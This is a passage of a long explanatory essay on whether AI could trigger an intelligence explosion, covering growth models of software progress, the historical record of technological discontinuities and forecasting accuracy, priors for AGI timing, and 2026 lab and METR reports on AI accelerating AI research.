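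Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ + φ − 1). If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.25, then 1 − φ is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.2, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
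| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12.3 years | 34 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years | 6 weeks |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Software still gets there when *r* is 0.8, but it takes longer, so a value below 1 means that progress slows rather than stops. *r* also doesn't determine how large the initial jump would be when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Even if *r* were below 1, that jump could produce a burst of progress, which would then fade.

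Ord notes that AI systems in this model become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. Yudkowsky similarly argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. However, the model also assumes that AI does all the research and that research needs no increase in other inputs, and both assumptions make an explosion more likely.

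### Estimates of *r*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, as reported by Chan and colleagues, were between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed at that time. According to the paper, the study found that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence is not conclusive.

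Outside AI, *r* varies widely. If λ is 1, Jones's β of about 3 for the whole American economy corresponds to an *r* of about a third, and his β of about 0.2 for chips corresponds to an *r* of about 5. The estimates for software lie between them. Yudkowsky had argued that if difficulty increased regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less than exponential progress. That is true only if the number of engineers stays the same. The American economy grew exponentially with an *r* well below 1 because research effort kept growing.

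Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if *r* stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else limited research. But such projections are very sensitive to *r*. With λ at 1, a tenfold increase in the growth rate requires software to become about 130 times as efficient if *r* is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. From the same starting pace, the speedup also takes nearly three times as long at the lower value. Nobody has shown that software can improve a millionfold on the same hardware, so an *r* slightly above 1 is weak support for a dramatic explosion.

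These estimates come from a period when people did the research, so Lucas's criticism applies to them as much as to Moore's law. The self-improvement view therefore also extrapolates from the past. It projects the relationship between research effort and progress, while the normal-technology view projects the pace of adoption.

### A continuous rise can still be very fast

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a scenario based on this loop, in which AI companies use their own models to speed up research, which produces better models, until AI far surpasses people. The most capable systems then help remove barriers to adoption elsewhere, as Alexander argued in his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In that reply, the AI Futures Project expected the loop to begin within two to ten years.

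Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues expect the automation of research to be gradual, and their model contains no discontinuities. They compare its curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

This exchange shows how easily people confuse three claims:

- **A discontinuity** is a jump from one level to a much higher one without passing through the levels between.
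- **A fast continuous rise** passes through every level, but quickly. It doesn't require growth to accelerate. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year, although its growth rate never changes.
- **A change in the growth law** is a change in how the growth rate depends on the size of the thing growing. This happens in the model above when research labour stops depending on how many people laboratories can hire and starts depending on *A*. Such a change may be hard to notice at first. If *r* is 1.05 and λ is 1, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last.

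In the scenario, a change in the growth law causes a fast, continuous rise. Evidence that AI research is being automated gradually does not count against this prediction, but the predicted speed could be wrong even if the law does change.

The word "slow" causes similar confusion. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the recent rate. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff in this sense may still expect explosive growth soon afterwards. The definition excludes only a jump from ordinary growth to doubling in a year without an intermediate stage. It also measures output, not capability, so the takeoff could still count as fast if AI improved enormously inside a few companies before the economy had time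 to respond.

Ord adds that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies improve their systems in rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level is 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine, 1,806 after a year, and above 3 million three months later. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite on every date because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

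Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall that far, so he treats faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite as the default form of an explosion. His argument is a good reason to distrust the infinities in these models, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about speed, as the example of three-month rounds shows.

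### Limits that better design cannot remove

Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that this objection applies to building powerful AI as well as deploying it. To go beyond what people already know about medicine or society, AI will probably need experiments on people and organizations. Societies probably won't let such experiments multiply quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't.

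The AI Futures Project argues that future systems may need less data to learn to drive, and it extends this argument to learning about society. Some people have advanced social science mainly by reading history and talking to others. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently good learner might extract a great deal from them. The project sees no reason why learning efficiency should stop improving at the human level.

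This is less convincing where the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet, as with a drug that nobody has taken. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is mostly about what AI can do in the world after a company has built it, and is compatible with very rapid progress in fields where computers can run the tests. Both sides could then be right for a while, if AI improves quickly inside a few companies while the economy outside them changes slowly.

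Another objection is that the loop might fail even inside the companies, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. Suppose a convincing test of a new training method occupies 1% of a company's computers for a month. The company can then run at most 1,200 tests a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. AI researchers might choose better tests, but to run more of them they would need more hardware or tests that use less computing power.

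The model can include this limit. Suppose that research effort equals labour^*a* × experiments^(1 − *a*), where *a* measures the importance of labour, and that the number of useful experiments is fixed. The exponent in the growth equation becomes *a*λ + φ − 1, so acceleration requires *a* × *r* to be above 1. If *r* is 1.9, *a* has to be above about 0.53, and if *r* is 1.2, above about 0.83. If labour and experiments mattered equally, *r* would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. This formula favours acceleration, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing experiments.

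Whether the number of useful experiments would be fixed depends on how large they have to be. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If small experiments remain informative, more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve such predictions. But researchers may also learn little from small tests about what works at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, roughly the information needed to estimate *a*.

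Training time is another constraint, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, or make training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either method can help. Some tasks might also be hard to automate. They cite a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome this obstacle, though no one has good data on which tasks those are.

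Training data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already rely on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model can learn from its own attempts. Much AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is often slower, noisier and more expensive. Even if AI does speed up AI research, it may therefore become far better at improving software well before it becomes as good at discovering medicines.

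## How often trends break and how well forecasters project them

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on causes specific to AI. Before weighing those causes, a forecaster can check how often technological trends have broken in the past and how accurately people have projected trends years ahead. This history gives a starting estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust using evidence about AI.

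### Sudden jumps in technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred years or more as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from it.

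| | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 32% |

The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey that found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The post assumes that a third of those would pass a stricter check, which would make the share 8%.

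Large, robust jumps occurred in the 38 trends at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a trend would have about a 7% chance of one between 2026 and 2100. The rate for modern technologies could be higher, since most jumps came after 1800, or lower, because of how the researchers chose their trends.

Whether a trend has broken can also depend on which curve is fitted to the data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with an exponential curve through the sizes of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Instead, nobody built a ship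 larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. This is a single case, but it shows that a hyperbolic trend can fit well until shortly before the date when it predicts infinity, and then stop.

Some jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not raise the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Forecasters could have anticipated the jump by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking only the speed of ocean crossings. AI's usefulness might jump in the same way in jobs that require a minimum level of reliability.

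Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old rate.

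An invention's fame did not reliably predict whether it caused a discontinuity. Penicillin produced none in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. The nuclear bomb increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

### Projecting the cost of a technology

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a forecaster would have done by simply extending past trends, which the survey of jumps doesn't show. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. From each past date, they projected costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the average rate of change in the six most recent years of costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

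They assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by a typical percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. In the simplest version, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*² / *m*

where *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it is the larger of the two whenever the forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past. With *m* at 5, the typical error after 20 years is about nine times the error after one.

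Errors in the real forecasts grew with time in almost exactly this way. They were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but the model matched them once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that. Some trends changed course, but not often or drastically enough to make forecasting useless. Using more years of data also reduced the errors, which suggests that the underlying rates of improvement were fairly stable.

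The formula also shows that projecting a trend improves most on assuming no change when the trend is fast compared with its noise. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred after ten years, while a projection from six years of data would typically have been wrong by a factor of five or six. Solar panel costs fell by only about 10% a year, with large swings around the trend. Assuming no change and projecting from six years of data would both typically have been wrong by a factor of about three after ten years, though a projection from 33 years of data would have reduced that to about two.

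Farmer and Lafond's study has two limits that matter for forecasts of AI. First, they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly improving, including crude oil and nuclear power, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know in advance whether it will clearly improve. Second, progress at the longest horizons was somewhat slower than projected, though there is little data at those horizons.

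Twenty years is also much shorter than the time to 2100. If the formula held for 74 years, the typical error for a trend with ten years of data would be about 2.4 times that for an equally noisy trend with 150 years of data. This favours the long record of economic growth over the short record of modern AI, but only if the process behind each stays the same. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

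### How far ahead experts can see

In the most famous test of forecasts based on judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than both the experts and the simple rules.

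Experts' accuracy varied widely around this average. Those who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than chance. Those who combined many sources and often changed their minds, whom he called foxes, beat chance and sometimes beat the simple rules. Neither political ideology nor qualifications explained the difference. Anyone who forecasts the whole century from any single historical curve is reasoning like a hedgehog.

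These predictions mostly looked one to five years ahead, and many things barely change in that time. That predicting "more of the same" worked over five years is therefore weak evidence that it will work over 75 years.

Tetlock had also asked some participants in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report the results for two subjects: which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and which would see their borders change. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose subjects where change was rare, affecting 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, but not so rare that the answers were obvious.

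The scores measure how well forecasters ranked the cases. For nuclear weapons, the score is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen country that acquired them as more likely to do so than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for other experts on the 25-year nuclear forecasts, and the specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. Borders were harder to forecast. Even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, and specialists did no better than the others.

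This is good evidence that some long-range forecasts are informative. But a forecaster could score well by ranking countries correctly while giving every country far too high a probability. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses. The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they supposed that a nuclear war had taken place.

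The study also looked at a mistake people make when working out the chance of an event over a century from its chance each year. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening within 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People who think less carefully about probability may add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. By the same calculation, even someone who puts the chance of a lasting change in the world's economic growth rate at only 1% a year should put the chance of one by 2100 at about 52%.

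### Whether anyone can forecast the long run

Some people go further and conclude from the record of failed predictions that nobody can forecast the distant future at all. In complex systems, tiny differences grow until they dominate the result, which is why weather forecasts lose their value after about a week. In societies, people also respond to what they expect others to do, which makes forecasting harder. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of the 2011 Arab uprisings. Intelligence agencies had known for years that the region was unstable, but could not have known that one fruit seller's protest in Tunisia would set off revolts in several countries.

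Long-range forecasts also depend on many intermediate steps, each of which could go differently. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in a forecasting tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. The criticism has some merit, because a number such as "12% by 2100" looks as precise as a weather forecast but lacks a record of thousands of earlier forecasts, checked against outcomes, to show how far to trust it.

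One reply is that people can estimate an event's risk even when they can't predict its date. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to judging houses on a hillside. An engineer can't say when a house will slide down, but can say that steep slopes and shallow foundations make it more likely. On this view, accuracy declines at different rates in different subjects, so people have to measure the rate for each.

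Researchers have hardly begun to measure how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about this consist of anecdotes, with optimists listing old predictions that came true and pessimists listing ones that failed. A proper experiment takes at least ten years. Old forecasts are a poor substitute, because many were too vague to score, and for others nobody kept collecting the necessary data. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's long-range study, praises the study for assessing a whole set of forecasts instead of picking memorable ones.

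People who plan for the future can't avoid forecasting it. Gardner and Tetlock recommend preparing for surprises instead of trying to predict them all, for example by making buildings resistant to earthquakes. But they point out that deciding how much to spend on protecting a skyscraper requires estimating how likely an earthquake is. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar argument about policy in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that officials who discuss the dangers of AI already assume some probability, and that stating it lets other people see where they disagree.

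Planners' need for forecasts doesn't show that the forecasts are good. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". A bad forecast can be worse than none if it persuades people to prepare for only one outcome.

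Like Hume's argument, scepticism about long-run forecasts counts against a forecast of steady 3% growth as much as against one of explosive growth. It is a better reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, and to make plans that would work in several of them, than to expect any one path.

### How much evidence an unusual forecast needs

Many people feel that a forecast of radical change this century requires exceptionally strong evidence. Karnofsky tried to make that feeling precise in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was defending a forecast that AI would bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", with a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His definition centres on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

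He treats the objection as a claim about prior probability, meaning how likely something is before one considers the detailed evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the strength of evidence required:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so raising it to two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1, takes a likelihood ratio of 8. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, reaching the same probability would take a ratio of about 2,000. Much of the argument over the burden of proof is therefore about which prior is reasonable.

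Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Counting centuries gives a very low prior for that claim, because there have been at least hundreds of them and only one can be the most important. He replies that this century is already unusual because it falls so close to the beginning of modern technology, and he raises the prior to roughly 1 in 1,000. Moving from that prior to his estimate still requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430, and he accepts that some burden of proof remains.

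Experts' past forecasts of human-level AI provide another prior for judging their current ones. Karnofsky cites a review that found experts had predicted human-level AI was close less consistently than people suppose. Researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts described human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. This one clear period of failed predictions is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that experts are always too optimistic.

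Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" is the most systematic attempt to set a prior for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began and who learns only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded. By Karnofsky's account, Davidson's best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

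Laplace's law, in the form given in the first section, starts by assuming a 50% chance of success at the first attempt. That is far too generous for a problem as hard as AI. A more flexible version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success at the first attempt, *p*. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

Setting *p* at one half gives Laplace's law again. The table uses a *p* of 1 in 300. These figures are illustrations, not Davidson's results.

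| What counts as an attempt | Failures up to 2026 | Attempts from 2026 to 2100 | Chance of success by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 74 | 17% |
| A year since 2012 | 14 | 74 | 19% |
| A year since 8000 BCE | about 10,000 | 74 | 0.7% |
| A year's research at today's level, with effort constant from now on | 14 | 74 | 19% |
| A year's research at today's level, with effort doubling every decade | 14 | about 2,400 | 89% |

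The last two rows assume that research effort has doubled every ten years since 1956, so all the work done so far amounts to only about 14 years of work at today's level.

When *p* is low, starting the count in 1956 gives nearly the same answer as starting it in 2012, although under Laplace's original law that choice moved the answer from 51% to 83%. Starting at the dawn of farming changes the answer a lot if each year counts as one attempt, but much less if attempts are measured by effort, because people have done most of their research recently. Karnofsky reports that Davidson's results are also less sensitive to the starting date than one might expect.

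The estimates also depend heavily on other choices. With attempts counted as years since 1956, a *p* of 1 in 100 gives 30% instead of 17%, and a *p* of 1 in 1,000 gives 6%. A forecaster has to choose between them by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals, which is the reference class problem again. The last row assumes that research effort rises about 170-fold by 2100, which someone who holds the slowdown view would not expect unless AI did much of the research. The formula shows which assumptions matter, but forecasters still need arguments about causes to settle them.

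Davidson's priors give enough reason to reject the common objection that seventy years of failure is strong evidence that success is centuries away. Seventy years is a short time to work on a very hard problem. But the priors are much too low to establish that strong AGI will arrive this century, since even Davidson's highest figure for 2100 is well below one half. They also concern only the arrival of the technology. Whether economic growth would then accelerate is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

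In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky accepts that the present discussion is small and insular, and that several of the reports he relies on came from his own organization. He still argues against waiting for a mature field of experts to agree, because a consensus could take decades to form and the technology might arrive first. This is a good reason to investigate that possibility and prepare for it, but it doesn't make it more likely.

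### What AI's own record adds

The general record suggests that projecting a fast technological trend usually works better than expecting it to stop, and the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined fit this pattern. The first was the playing strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so steady that a single result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. Extending the trend would have worked well for most of that period, while a forecast that programs would stay at about the same strength would have become less accurate every year.

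The second case was the error rate in an annual contest to label images. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and helped start the present boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend. That comparison is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years of results. Grace acknowledges that two cases are too few to show that progress in AI is always smooth.

People's judgments about AI are harder to assess. One organized attempt to collect them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included both experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates after reading other people's. Rose Hadshar, in a summary she wrote with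 the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', but the outcome will probably do little to show which group was right. The absence of a catastrophe would be only about 0.3% more probable on the superforecasters' estimate than on the experts'. Forecasts of rare disasters are almost impossible to check one at a time, so questions about the pace of AI progress are more useful for testing forecasters.

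For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk, which might mean that better forecasters are less worried. But the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. She also sees little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike those in the past.

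The teams disagreed about what AI's record implied. Some argued that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor history and that progress might require new breakthroughs. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than people predicted and that larger models might continue to improve. Both groups were describing real errors, since researchers in the 1960s expected too much and many of their successors expected too little. A forecaster who measured capabilities and extended the trend would not have had to choose between optimism and pessimism.

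Even a successful projection of AI capabilities would not show that economic growth is about to change. In Grace's survey, measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. A score on an AI test is more like a single feature than like an economy's total output. The nuclear bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The first working transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delivery time of a short message from more than a week to minutes or hours, but a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. American income per head kept growing at about 2% a year through the arrival of aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers.

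## Whether AI is speeding up research and the economy

Earlier inventions hardly changed American income growth. AI could be an exception if it speeds up the research that produces better AI, or if more capable AI raises economic output. By late 2026 there was evidence on both possibilities, although most of the evidence on research came from the companies that build AI.

### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

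Suppose AI does 80% of a job ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that took 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster, however good the AI. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

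Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling depends only on the work that AI leaves unchanged. It disappears if AI speeds up every step, including waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals as well as the work people do.

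Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the time people needed to review code became the constraint as Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more.

The limit can also apply inside AI software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power at first, perfecting the one AI can improve at most doubles the system's efficiency. The economists therefore think AI progress is likely to come in spurts, which fade unless AI also learns to improve the processes that are limiting progress.

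People who agree about what AI can do today can still disagree enormously about its future effect, because that effect depends so much on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 95% to 99% raises the ceiling on its effect fivefold. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says one has now solved a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics that models will improve at it in the same way.

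Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in work whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across all kinds of work. Patel's comparison is convincing for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but less so for deciding which projects deserve months of computing time, because nobody finds out quickly whether the decision was right.

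### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies choose to measure and publish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

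These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how fast research advances. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power also limits research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had many more computers than in 2025.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Within the same week, experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that computing power is scarce and that a larger workforce of AI researchers would soon run short of it.

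The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used OpenAI's figures to argue that AI is still far from doing research alone. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, with little improvement by July. He would expect a model of that period to reach 80% on standard coding tests with tasks of around four hours, 16 times as long.

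Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. OpenAI's researchers also chose when to step in, and some may have done so to save time on tasks the agent would eventually have finished. Even so, OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. If an agent had an 86% chance of completing each 15-minute step and could not repair its mistakes, it would complete an eight-hour sequence less than 1% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, but research projects last for months and so involve many more steps.

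Anthropic measures how much of its internal AI research and development its models lead. It reported that they completed 26% of this work in August 2026 with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Naam notes that the same index shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but completing none of it with full autonomy. The rise from 1% to 26% is very fast, but by the arithmetic above, doing a quarter of the work instantly would make the whole only about a third faster.

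Deciding what to research is harder to automate than writing code, and Anthropic has tested its models on this too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models from 2025. As with the index, the company designed the test and reported the result itself.

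### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The private version described this estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have passed two already. An outside evaluator that read the private version calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

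That evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The August statement and the November headline of "twice as fast" therefore rest on almost the same number, although people could easily read one as a denial and the other as an alarm.

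Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's staff worked independently, but Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the findings harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

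Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might simply reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI, though they think other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

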